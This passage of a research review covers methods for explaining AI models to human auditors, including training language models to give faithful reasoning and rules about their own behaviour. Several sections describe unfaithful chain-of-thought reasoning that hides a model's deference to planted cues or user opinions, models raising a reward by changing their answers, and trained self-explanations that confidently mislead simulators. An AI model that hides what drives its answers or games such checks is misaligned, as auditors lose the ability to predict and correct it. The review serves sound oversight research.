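Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) also inferred beliefs from actions. In *More Than Irrational*, they simulated users who see an object in a maze and must then walk to the matching one, but may forget what they saw. A program estimated each user's forgetfulness from her movements, and its error fell by 90% within 45 steps. The program could remind the user of what she had seen or, for a larger penalty, suggest where to go. It earned reward when she reached the goal.

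The program mostly left users with good memories alone and gave more help, including reminders, to moderately forgetful users. It gave the most forgetful users more direct instructions, since they would soon forget a reminder. So although the program kept a detailed estimate of what each user believed, it corrected beliefs only when that was worthwhile for getting the user to the goal. Zhu and colleagues have not yet tested it with real people.

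Household robots raise a similar issue. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that estimates what a person believes about the objects around her and identifies which objects are worth telling her about. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) mentions a person's false belief only if it interferes with their task. In one example, a man can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, so the robot gets it from the refrigerator and hands it to him.

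An explanation agent has a reason to correct false beliefs that are harmless today. If the loan officer wrongly thinks the model rejects students, this may not matter in a week when no students apply. But the agent will lose reward if a student appears in the test.

### Knowing now and knowing later

People can use information well but be unable to recall it shortly afterwards. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) asked 114 people to monitor 24 changing numbers from four drones and click on any that became critical. For half the participants, a program planned spoken alerts to make their beliefs about the critical readings as accurate as possible. It left out details they could fill in from an earlier briefing, which saved time for other alerts. The comparison group heard each problem described in full, in the order it arose, until the speaking time ran out.

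People with the planned alerts caught 85.8% of the problems, compared with 78.5% in the other group. After each scene of about 17 seconds, both groups marked which readings they thought had been critical, with no reliable difference between them. One participant said of the problems that "each one was forgotten as the next came up". Das and colleagues can't tell whether people never formed an overall picture or formed one and lost it.

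It does little harm if someone watching drones forgets a problem that has already passed, but an auditor needs to remember what she has learned so that she can apply it to inputs she hasn't seen yet. If a test lets her keep looking at the explanation, it may measure only her momentary awareness.

Help with a task can also get in the way of learning to do it. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, designed a form of shared control that steers learners towards situations in which they have the most to learn. It scores each situation by

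expected task reward with help − expected task reward without help

The score is low when a situation is so easy that the learner needs no help, or so hard that help makes no difference. The program adds this score to the task reward when it plans.

Thirty people drove a simulated racing car, first alone, then in two practice laps, then alone again. Those who practised with the new method improved their unassisted lap times about five times as much as those who practised with ordinary shared control. People who practised with no help improved even more, but had more than twice as many collisions during practice. In a simulated version of Lunar Lander, learners trained with the new method also flew better alone than those trained with the 2018 copilot. Srivastava and colleagues call for longer studies, since these sessions lasted about an hour, too short to measure how much people retain.

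### Does the program need to know what the person wants?

A shared-control agent needs some information about the person's goal. Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, built a robot arm that helps disabled people eat. It keeps a probability b(g) for each possible goal g, such as the tofu or a glass of water, and updates it as the person moves a joystick. If s is the arm's current position, the automatic part of its movement is

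Σ b(g) × (g − s)

When the robot is almost certain that the person wants the tofu, this moves the arm towards it. If the robot thinks two goals are equally likely, and they are equally far away on opposite sides, the two terms cancel and the person gets no help. In a trial with two disabled adults, the full system, which also learned how to interpret their joystick movements, helped them prepare food more quickly and accurately than standard controls did.

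The 2018 copilot did not need a list of goals, but it needed to know whether the person had succeeded. Assistive state estimation can help someone without knowing their goal, since accurate beliefs are useful for most purposes, but it must know the goal to learn the person's bias.

Even a known goal may not include everything the person cares about. *SAPS* (2026) cites an experiment with 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, in which some preferred keeping control to getting the best performance.

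An explanation agent can calculate its reward without knowing the officer's purpose, because the reward depends on whether she correctly predicts the model's decisions about applicants. But her purpose should affect which applicants are in the test. If a bank is worried about its treatment of self-employed people, the test needs to include plenty of them, or the agent will have little reason to explain those cases.

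### Where the line blurs

Mathematically, explaining a model can be a special case of correcting beliefs. Suppose the "state of the world" is the model's output on an input x. The program can run the model, so it gives a probability of 1 to the true output f(x), and the KL divergence reduces to

−ln h(f(x))

where h(f(x)) is the probability that the auditor gives to that output. If she gives it 50%, the divergence is 0.69, and if she gives it 90%, it is 0.11. A perception assistant that reduced this figure across many new inputs would be an explanation agent. The practical difference is that a spacecraft's tilt changes from one second to the next, while the model stays the same, so what the auditor learns about it can remain useful.

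Some programs do both. X-ToM explained a vision system, but part of its reward came from players recognising an image. Silva and colleagues' driving programs used explanations to help people judge advice.

A person who can already see a model's recommendation doesn't need to predict it. A loan officer who sees "reject", for example, needs to know whether the rejection is a mistake. Learning that the model penalises irregular income could help her predict rejections, but it could help her overrule mistaken ones only if she also realises that such applicants often repay.

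Better decisions are not evidence of a better mental model, as Röber and colleagues' house-price experiment illustrates. A study of the loan officer could measure both by recording her decisions while she has help, then removing the assistant and the recommendations and asking her to predict what the model would do with new applicants.

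## Could the agent plan from a model of the auditor instead?

In principle, the agent could use a model of the auditor to predict how each explanation would change the auditor's answers. It could then compare explanations before showing any of them, instead of trying them out on thousands of people. The hand-written rule that Yeung and colleagues tested makes no such predictions, so it can show someone the same unhelpful prototypes three times. Planning avoids this only if the model of the auditor is reasonably accurate.

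### Choosing examples for a Bayesian learner

Bayesian teaching assumes that a learner considers several hypotheses and uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities when she sees evidence. The teacher knows the right conclusion, θ, and looks for examples that would lead her to it. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, give the general formula. The teacher shows a set of examples D with probability

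P(D | θ) = P(learner concludes θ | D) × P(D) ÷ Z

where P(D) expresses any advance preference, for instance for small sets, and Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible sets. In practice, the teacher can simply show one of the sets with the highest values.

In an invented example, a radiologist thinks there is an 80% chance that her COVID-19 classifier relies on the lungs and a 20% chance that it relies on the side marker. In fact, it relies on the marker. The program can show her one of three X-rays, all of which have the marker and which the classifier labeled "COVID-19".

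| X-ray | Chance of this output if the classifier relies on the lungs | Chance if it relies on the marker | Her new belief in the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly diseased lungs | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |
| Unclear lungs | 0.5 | 0.9 | 31% |
| Healthy lungs | 0.1 | 0.9 | 69% |

For the healthy lungs, the calculation is 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69. She learns nothing from the diseased lungs, because both hypotheses predict the same output. With no advance preference, the teacher would show the healthy lungs 0.69 ÷ (0.20 + 0.31 + 0.69) = 58% of the time.

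The teacher in this example already knows that the classifier relies on the marker, which is the kind of fact an audit should uncover. Experiments with image classifiers avoid this problem by making θ a single output. The program can always run the classifier on an image to get that output, then look for examples that would lead the learner to it.

### Explaining an image classifier

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 631 online workers predicted which of two labels, such as "barn" or "flagpole", a neural network had given to each of 150 photographs. The network had mislabelled 100 of them. Depending on their group, people saw four example images (two from each category), saliency maps, both or neither.

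To choose the examples, the program needed a model of the learner, and the researchers used the classifier's own network. If f(y) measures how well the photograph fits the two examples of category y, the learner picks the classifier's label y* over the alternative y with probability

f(y*) ÷ (f(y*) + f(y))

A set of examples counted as "helpful" if this probability was above 0.8.

People who saw helpful examples and saliency maps correctly predicted 55.0% of the network's outputs, compared with 49.8% for people who saw neither. They predicted more of its mistakes (44.0% compared with 32.5%) but fewer of its correct answers (78.9% compared with 85.3%). At these rates, the explanations would lower overall prediction accuracy on any set where the network was right more than about 64% of the time, though an auditor searching for errors might accept that.

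The improvement on mistakes seems to have come from the saliency maps. Helpful examples beat "random" ones only when the network was right. The researchers had chosen the random sets so that about half would point the learner to the wrong label. Overall, people who saw examples did not do significantly better than people who saw none.

When the classifier was wrong, the learner model's predictions had no detectable relationship to whether people answered correctly. This isn't surprising, since the learner model processes images exactly as the classifier does. If the classifier mistakes a barn for a flagpole, a few examples may easily lead the learner model to the same mistake, while a person still sees a barn. Yang and colleagues found that people tend to assume the classifier will label an image as they would, but the learner model doesn't include that assumption.

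The test also didn't measure whether people could apply what they had learned to new images. The screen explained the same output they had to predict, using examples the program had chosen to point to that output. People could just pick the category whose examples looked more like the photograph.

Folke and colleagues used the same approach with seven radiology residents and a medical student. Their classifier was for detecting pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. For each X-ray, the program drew 10,000 sets of four examples, each with one true positive, one true negative, one false positive and one false negative. It refitted the classifier's final step to each set, then showed the participants a set for which the refitted classifier reproduced the original output almost with certainty.

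Participants correctly predicted six of eight outputs on average. The test was balanced, so someone who always gave the true diagnosis would have scored four. But nobody made predictions without explanations, and participants also saw a saliency map of each X-ray they were asked about. The map showed the classifier's pixel-by-pixel estimate of where the pneumothorax was, so a bright map would largely have revealed the classifier's output.

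### Building the learner from observations of people

A more realistic learner would forget things and take shortcuts. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 24 students to think aloud while they used either a list of weights or a decision tree to work out how a classifier would respond to items described by six attributes. The researchers identified seven strategies, such as roughly adding up the weighted values or following the tree from branch to branch. They then wrote a program, CoXAM, that simulates a person choosing between these strategies. The simulated person weighs the chance of being right against the time each strategy takes, and sometimes fails to recall a weight or a rule.

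CoXAM matched the answers of 340 people better than standard machine-learning models did, and it reproduced most of the main patterns in their results. Weights helped people more with a wine-quality classifier, and rules helped more with an edible-mushroom classifier. But people found rules harder to apply from memory than with the decision tree in front of them. An agent with such a model could work out that a decision tree is a poor choice for an auditor who can't consult it later.

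Bin Rawshan and colleagues propose CoXAM as a testbed for comparing explanations. It covers only weights and rules for tabular data, so an agent couldn't use it to choose saliency maps for a radiologist.

### Correcting someone's picture of a plan

Other researchers have used models of the listener to explain plans. A robot's behaviour may look odd to someone who has false beliefs about its task. Model reconciliation explains the behaviour by correcting those beliefs, ideally as few as possible.

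*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a new warehouse employee who wonders why a robot has made a detour to a docking station. The robot is carrying a fragile box, and fragile boxes need an inspection there. If the program has a complete model of what the employee believes about the task, it can replace some of those beliefs with the facts and check whether the detour is the best plan under the revised model. The best explanation is the set of facts that makes the detour the best plan and takes the least effort to communicate.

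Programs rarely have such a model, so Sreedharan and colleagues learned a substitute from people's reactions. People watched the robot, received some of the facts and marked each of its steps as understandable or not. A decision tree learned to predict these labels from the step and the facts the person had seen. The program then looks for the set of facts M that minimises

cost of telling the person M + α × (number of steps she would still find inexplicable)

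where α sets how much an inexplicable step matters.

The researchers recruited 45 online workers and excluded seven who had found nothing odd before receiving an explanation. The tree predicted the labels of the other 38 with 93.5% accuracy. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of always guessing "understandable", which might also be high if most steps were unremarkable.

The tree did learn something useful about people, though. It predicted that they needed to hear only that fragile boxes require inspection at the station, presumably because they could infer that this box was fragile. The formal method would have told them more. But the researchers did not test the explanations it selected on new people. They also point out that the method does not require the messages to be true.

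### When the type of person is unknown

The warehouse study assumed that everyone starts with similar beliefs. Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021), in *Not all users are the same*, allow for several types of people. Their program works out the smallest set of facts that would make the robot's behaviour understandable to each person in the training data, then groups people who need similar facts. When it meets someone new, it treats her type as a hidden part of the state, which makes the choice of explanations a partially observable decision process. After she labels the robot's steps, the program updates the probability b(t) that she belongs to type t:

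new b(t) ∝ P(her labels | facts she has heard, type t) × old b(t)

Suppose a rescue robot drives through a puddle, and the explaining agent considers two types of auditor equally likely. It expects an auditor who thinks puddles damage the robot to find this step odd 90% of the time, and one who worries only about fences to find it odd 10% of the time. If the auditor finds the step odd, the probability that she is worried about puddles rises from 50% to 90%. The agent can therefore learn about her by holding back an explanation and seeing whether she finds the step odd.

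In simulations, a simple method that never plans to gather information in this way performed about as well as one that looked two steps ahead. Soni and colleagues had expected this, because people's labels reveal their type anyway. Such planning may also add little for an explanation agent that receives twelve predictions after every explanation.

Modelling people's types mattered much more. In one setting of the rescue task, both methods did 0.93 points worse than a program that knew the person's type from the start, while a program that treated everyone as the same type did 12.06 points worse.

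The researchers then gave each of forty participants one of five sets of false beliefs about the rescue task. Half received personalised explanations, and half received explanations designed to suit all five sets of beliefs.

| Average result | Explanations for every type | Personalised explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken (seconds) | 120 | 101 |
| Steps still inexplicable at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 |
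| Quiz score out of 4 | 2.6 | 3.45 |

Each difference was statistically significant on its own, though none would remain significant after a strict correction for testing three measures. The experiment is fairly good evidence that personalised explanations can work better than giving everyone the same one, but the conditions were ideal. Participants had exactly the false beliefs on the program's list, and the program had learned from simulated people with the same five sets of beliefs.

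*Mind the Prompt* (2026) also uses a partially observable decision process to explain plans. Its system, COMPASS, chooses the tone, format and level of detail of an explanation that a language model writes. When a user accepts or rejects the explanation, COMPASS adjusts the rewards for users with the same profile. It therefore learns what people will accept, which may differ from what helps them predict a plan.

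### A listener whose attention varies

SNAPE-PM, the Quarto program by Robrecht and colleagues, has the most detailed model of the listener. Besides her grasp of each fact, it tracks four traits, such as expertise and attentiveness, and rates each as low, medium or high. It does this with a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which each estimate depends on its previous value and on new evidence. For expertise e, the update has the form

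new b(e) ∝ P(feedback | e) × Σ P(e | e′) × old b(e′)

where the sum runs over her possible previous levels e′. The feedback consists of clicks on a happy or unhappy face and typed questions. Frequent positive clicks suggest expertise, while unusually slow typing with many deletions suggests a high mental load.

These estimates feed into formulas for how much each kind of explanation would help. If the listener's expertise is E, on a scale from 0 to 1, the program expects a simple new fact to reach one of these levels of understanding:

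Plain statement: 0.5 × (1 + 0.5E)

Comparison with another game: 0.5 × (1 + E²)

For a novice with E = 0.3, the plain statement gives 0.575 and the comparison gives 0.545. For an expert with E = 0.8, they give 0.70 and 0.82, so the program would compare Quarto with chess.

Attentiveness matters when the program returns to a fact the listener hasn't understood. If her attentiveness is 0.4, the program estimates a 40% chance that she will understand the fact from an example and a 70% chance that she will understand it from a repetition.

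These figures change whenever the listener responds, so SNAPE-PM sets up a new decision problem each time. It solves the problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the conversation and runs most of its simulations on the promising ones. To keep this fast enough for conversation, SNAPE-PM divides the game's rules into blocks and plans one block at a time.

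In the 2025 simulations, the program took about 135 steps to explain the game to the quickest of the four listeners with consistent behaviour and 482 to the slowest. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) then tested SNAPE-PM on 199 people in three groups. One group saw each fact once and couldn't respond, another used a version that tracked only their knowledge, and the third used the full program.

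People who used the full program understood the game significantly better than those who couldn't respond. But they also had about 146 turns of explanation instead of 80 and could ask questions, either of which might explain the difference. People who used the version that tracked only knowledge fell in between and did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. The experiment doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the four additional estimates improve understanding.

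### Planning compared with learning from people

The table shows what each system explains and where its model of the listener came from.

| Work | What it explains | Source of the listener model | People in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Predictions about photographs | The classifier itself | 631 |
| Folke and colleagues | Predictions about X-rays | The classifier, refitted to four examples | 8 |
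| Bin Rawshan and colleagues | Predictions from tabular data | Observed strategies, fitted to people's answers | 340 |
| Sreedharan and colleagues | A robot's behaviour | Labels from 38 people | No separate test |
| Soni and colleagues | A robot's behaviour | Simulated people | 40 |
| SNAPE-PM | The rules of a board game | Mostly formulas the researchers wrote | 199 |

The main advantage of planning is that the program can start with few or no human responses, whereas training X-ToM took thousands of online workers. But researchers still need people to check whether a listener model is right. Yang and colleagues discovered where their model failed only by testing hundreds of people.

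A wrong model of the auditor can make a poor explanation look excellent. In the example above, the program expected the X-ray with healthy lungs to raise the radiologist's belief in the marker from 20% to 69%. But if she thinks that neural networks often detect signs of lung disease that people miss, she might give the output a probability of 0.6 under the lung hypothesis, instead of the 0.1 the program assumed. Her belief would then rise only to 27%. A policy trained on similar people's scores would learn to show this X-ray less often. A planning program would keep recommending it unless it compared its predictions with her answers.

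Updating the model during the conversation helps only if one of the available descriptions fits the auditor. Someone who worries about both puddles and fences fits none of the five types in Soni and colleagues' rescue task, but the program may still become confident that she belongs to one of them. SNAPE-PM may mistake an expert who rarely clicks for a distracted novice. In Robrecht and colleagues' simulations, listeners with consistent behaviour asked questions or commented in 10% to 40% of turns, while people in an earlier study of a similar agent did so in at most about 10%.

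Bayesian teaching suits a black-box classifier better than model reconciliation does, because choosing examples requires only inputs, outputs and some model of the learner. Both experiments built that model from the classifier's inner workings, however, so an auditor without access to them would need to model the learner with a different network. Model reconciliation needs a list of facts about how the system decides. A robot's designers can write one, but such a list may not exist for an X-ray classifier.

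The version that learns from people's labels would be easier to adapt. It predicts whether someone finds a robot's step understandable. An adapted version could predict whether an auditor will correctly guess the classifier's output on a given image, based on the explanations she has seen and her earlier answers. Yeung and colleagues' experiments may already have produced as many as 35,000 suitable data points. Data from the groups that saw randomly chosen explanations would be especially useful, because the choice of explanation did not depend on what those people already understood.

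## Can language models stand in for the auditor during training?

A language model could supply the reward that Yeung and colleagues proposed, because it can read an explanation and guess the predictive model's outputs. A program that replaces the human auditor in this way is called a simulator. People get tired or drop out, but with a simulator a researcher can collect as many predictions as she can pay for. Training X-ToM took thousands of online workers. Hase and Potts (2026) provide a small demonstration of the method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. The demonstration trains a model on 800 questions in about two and a half hours, for $6.25.

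Researchers who replaced the auditor also changed other parts of the design. In the methods below, the predictive model is itself a language model and explains its own behaviour. It usually gives one explanation, with no second round to respond to a listener's mistakes. In reinforcement learning terms, the action is the whole text of the explanation. The state includes the question but nothing about the auditor, so a model trained this way would give a radiologist and a lay person the same explanation.

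### Reasoning that lets a simulator predict the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can leave out whatever decided the answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with the remark "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the remark makes the model switch from A to B. If the written reasoning supports B without mentioning the remark, a reader will wrongly expect the model to answer B when the remark is absent.

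Counterfactual Simulation Training aims to make such reasoning more faithful, meaning closer to what caused the output. It has five steps:

1. The researchers make pairs of inputs. In one version, the original question contains a cue, such as the professor's opinion, and the counterfactual is the same question without it. In the other version, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least".
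2. The model answers both questions, writing out its reasoning.
3. A simulator reads the original question, reasoning and answer, then predicts the model's answer to the counterfactual question.
4. If the reasoning leads to a wrong prediction, the model rewrites it, with up to ten attempts to find a version that leads to a correct one.
5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely. The cycle then repeats, for up to six rounds.

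The score for a piece of reasoning r is

F = 1 if g(x, r, y, x′) = y′, and 0 otherwise

where g is the simulator's prediction, x and y are the original question and answer, and x′ and y′ are the counterfactual question and the model's answer to it. A second score, F₀, comes from giving the simulator everything except r. The difference F − F₀ is 1 if the reasoning helped the simulator, −1 if it misled it and 0 if it made no difference.

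In the example, a simulator given only the answer B would probably predict B for the question without the remark, so F₀ is 0. If the simulator is also given reasoning that A looks right but the model will defer to the professor, it can predict A, so F is 1.

Leaving out a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite, the training loss for each question is

−R ln p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R ln(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x))

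Here r⁺ is successful reasoning, r⁻ is failed reasoning, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the corresponding answers. The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator. The loss does not discourage the model from following the professor, as long as its reasoning mentions that it did.

In one of Hase and Potts's examples, the prompt asks whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat a doughnut that her husband had been saving, and adds that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mentioned the user's opinion but gave the minor nature of the offence as the reason for answering no. After training, its reasoning contained an argument that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, followed by the sentence "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The model still answered no, but a reader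 could now tell that it would have answered yes without the user's opinion.

### A large gain on cues and a small one elsewhere

For cues, Hase and Potts measure how well the simulator detects their influence with

G = √(share of influenced answers it detects × share of uninfluenced answers it recognises as such)

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. The training cues changed 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers to general-knowledge questions, so a simulator that always predicted "no change" would be right 65% of the time but have a G of 0.

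Training raised G by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, and by 31 to 48 points on four other sets of questions. In one of these, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87% of influenced answers after training, up from 12%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. Instructions were much less effective. When Hase and Potts described the test to another model, Qwen3-235B, and asked it to write reasoning that would pass, its G remained about 25 points below what training achieved.

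With related questions instead of cues, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Some of that gain must have come from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from better reasoning, because a simulator that never saw the reasoning also improved on two of the four sets of questions. On the other two sets, the advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3 points. There was no improvement on general-knowledge questions.

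When the explainer and the predictive model are the same network, training can also raise the reward by changing the model's answers. Yeung and colleagues did not have this problem. Their classifier never changed, so a higher score had to reflect a change in the participants.

The gain on cues is probably larger because the reasoning only has to mention one known influence. Training on cues also taught the model something fairly narrow. Hase and Potts found no transfer between cues and related questions. Even among cues, training helped much less when the cue counted against an option, such as a comment in the text marking it as incorrect. G rose from 53% to 57% for these cues and from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option. A model that had learned to report whatever influenced it should have done well on both.

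### How much of this is reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning plays a small part in the result with cues. By default, the model writes only one version of its reasoning for each of these questions, so there are no alternatives to compare. Most of the learning comes from imitating the rewritten versions.

Hase and Potts also tested reinforcement learning without rewriting, using eight versions of the reasoning per question. It took more than ten hours to reach a G of 78%, which rewriting had reached in two. On cues not used in training, rewriting achieved 81%, while reinforcement learning levelled off at around 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from an average of 137 words to 187, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged.

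Rewriting works well with cues because the researchers know what the reasoning should mention and can tell the model to mention it. With related questions, nobody knows this in advance, and rewriting succeeded at most 70–80% of the time. Hase and Potts therefore had the model write 16 versions per question and combined the two methods. An audit is more like the second case, since the auditor is looking for influences that nobody has identified yet.

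### Making a model's rules match its behaviour

An auditor usually wants to know how a model handles a whole class of inputs. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained language models to state general rules about their own behaviour. The model receives a question about itself, such as how it handles requests involving discrimination, and separately an actual request of that kind. It writes the rule without seeing its response to the request, and the response without seeing the rule. A function φ scores how well the two agree, and training minimises

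L = −E[φ(rule, response)]

where E again means the expected value. There are two ways to reduce this loss. Explanation training changes the rule to fit the responses, while behaviour training changes the responses to fit the rule. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the mixture:

λ × L(behaviour) + (1 − λ) × L(explanation)

Suppose the model's rule is to refuse all discriminatory requests, but it agrees to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. Explanation training would loosen the rule, and behaviour training would make the model refuse. A developer might well prefer behaviour training, but it defeats the purpose of an audit because it changes the system the auditor is supposed to judge.

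The first experiment used coins and needed no simulator. Pres and colleagues taught a model to produce sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own bias. For half of the coins, they also taught it to state the probability of heads. They then used explanation training on 40 of the others, where the only evidence of the bias was the model's own flips. If the model states a probability p and produces h heads and t tails, the score is

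φ = h ln p + t ln(1 − p)

For seven heads and three tails, stating a bias of 0.7 scores −6.1, stating 0.5 scores −6.9 and stating 0.2 scores −11.9. The reward is therefore highest when the stated bias matches the share of heads in the flips.

The researchers used the last ten coins, which had no part in explanation training, to test whether this carried over to new coins. They compared the stated biases with the model's flips using R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the model does no better than stating the average for every coin. R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained directly on the true biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62. Ten coins are too few to distinguish 0.64 from 0.62, but explanation training seems to have taught the model to report a pattern in its behaviour that nobody had described to it.

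The second experiment was about which requests Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, would refuse. The model wrote rules of two or three sentences, and a panel of language-model judges scored whether its responses followed them. The judges worked from conflicting ethical theories so that a vague rule would make them disagree. This was meant to stop the model from settling on the rule "be safe" for every situation, as it often had before. That rule is consistent with almost anything the model does, so it gives an auditor no useful information. A model could also score perfectly by refusing every request and saying so, so behaviour training penalised unnecessary refusals.

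Pres and colleagues then used Gemini 2.5 Flash as an outside auditor. It read each rule and wrote requests that the model should refuse if the rule were accurate, and others it should accept. Before training, the model refused only 36% of the requests it should have refused. After explanation training it refused 92%, and it still accepted 99% of the others. Pres and colleagues describe this as an improvement in the auditor's predictions, but Gemini wrote the requests and may have chosen clear-cut ones.

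A more demanding test used 400 requests that Gemini had written to be borderline. Gemini predicted whether the model would refuse each one, with and without the rule. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the rule achieved:

(accuracy with the rule − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

Explanation training raised this score from −0.09 to 0.81. If Gemini were right 60% of the time without a rule, a rule from before training would lower its accuracy to 56%, and one from after training would raise it to 92%. This gain is much larger than the one Hase and Potts found with related questions, but it concerns a single yes-or-no behaviour.

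Behaviour training made the model safer but apparently left its explanations useless to an auditor. The success rate of a standard set of attacks fell from 15% to 0.5%. On the borderline requests, however, the model scored −0.29, which means Gemini predicted its behaviour less accurately with the rule than without it.

The choice of training requests also matters. A second model, Qwen3-8B, refused so few of them that a vague rule scored as well as a precise one, because both fitted a long series of acceptances. For a similar reason, Pres and colleagues expect their method to miss rare behaviours.

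### Explanations that misled strong simulators

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for behaviour from ordinary conversations. Its system looks for odd responses to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma 3 was explaining a function that took two numbers named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it said that the inputs 10 and 2 would produce results from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. Only one of 30 responses made this mistake after the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the model had apparently inferred the wrong range from the original names.

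The researchers trained two models on thousands of such investigations to explain their own odd responses. They then asked five simulators, from the fairly small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, whether particular edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. They gave the simulators the original conversation, with or without the model's explanation. The explanations made no difference before training, but afterwards they helped the weakest simulators and made the strongest ones less accurate.

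Karvonen and colleagues attribute the harm to explanations that were confident, specific and often wrong. Strong simulators could already predict a good deal from the conversation, so only a very good explanation could help them, and they were capable enough to follow a wrong explanation to a wrong prediction. In a separate test of the explanations, users gave their opinion on a moral question, and the smaller model then explained its answer. After training, it attributed the answer to the user's opinion almost as often when the opinion hadn't mattered (82% of cases) as when it had (84%).

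Differences in the training and in the behaviour being explained may account for the conflict with the earlier results. Karvonen and colleagues trained their models to imitate written reports and did not reward them when a simulator predicted correctly. Such a reward might have discouraged some of the misleading explanations, so their study does not directly test Counterfactual Simulation Training or Self-CTRL. The behaviour was also harder to explain because it occurred in long conversations, which contain many possible causes, rather than in questions with an obvious planted cue. Karvonen and colleagues cite the contrast between Hase and Potts's gains of 35 and 2 points as evidence that results with cues may overstate how well a method works generally.

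The strength of the simulator also matters. If Karvonen and colleagues had tested only weak simulators, they would have concluded that training made the explanations more useful. It is unclear whether a human auditor is more like a weak simulator or a strong one, but a confident mistake in an explanation could do the most harm to an auditor who already predicts the model well.

The same study gives some reason to doubt that a model has to explain itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. After training on the same data, each model predicted the other's behaviour about as well as the other predicted its own. Earlier experiments with planted cues gave mixed results, but if this result is confirmed, a separate agent could explain a model as well as the model could explain itself. This matters for the radiologist, because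 an X-ray classifier can't write its own explanations.

### When the simulator does the task itself

A simulator can score well without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tests this by having four language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. As in Yeung and colleagues' test, half of the classifiers' outputs were wrong, so always giving the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, simulators scored above 70% when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. To reach 70%, a simulator that predicts all the classifier's correct outputs must also predict 40% of its errors, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Presumably some of the texts were hard for both the simulators and the classifiers.

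Adding explanations changed few predictions. For a classifier that sorted short biographies by medical profession, one explanation method showed words that counted against "dentist", such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", while another showed words that counted in its favour, such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". The simulator's average score was 71.2% with either method. Explanations made the clearest difference when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Explicitly telling the simulators to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

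The researchers conclude that the simulators probably relied mainly on their own ability to do the task. They don't claim that the explanations had no influence, and larger simulators, or ones that reason before answering, might use them more. In training, a simulator that makes the same prediction whatever the explanation would be a serious problem, because every explanation would earn the same reward and the explainer would learn nothing.

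Hase and Potts partly avoided this by keeping only related questions that the simulator and the model answered differently, so the simulator could not predict the model's answer just by giving its own. This makes their 2-point gain more credible, but the gain applies only to questions selected for that difference.

Another possible solution is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 0", so that without examples the simulator can only guess, but explanations can reveal what the labels stand for. The researchers showed this with an invented explanation that only links each label to its real name, for example "Class 0" to "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier decides, yet it beat every real method they tested. Banning the real names from explanations would not be enough, because a synonym would reveal just as much. Training with this reward would therefore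 favour explanations that reveal what the labels mean.

The paper recommends several precautions for evaluating explanations:

- include extra examples of the classifier's mistakes;
- compare each method with an explanation that deliberately leaks the labels;
- use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report their results separately;
- repeat the test often enough to get stable estimates, and report the size of the effect as well as its statistical significance;
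- choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily do by itself.

Most of these would also improve a training reward. For instance, training could reward an explanation only if it helped several different simulators more than the leaked labels did.

### Which explanations help a simulator?

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares several types of explanation using GPT-5 mini as the simulator. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For each of 1,204 question pairs, the simulator was given a model's answer to the first question and predicted that model's answer to the second, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions from adding each type of explanation, in percentage points, as a range across the three models.

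| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence plus its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

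Adding important words to an important sentence reduced the benefit, so mixing types of evidence does not always help. Using three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Yeung and colleagues got their best results by combining saliency maps with prototypes, but their participants saw the two in separate rounds.

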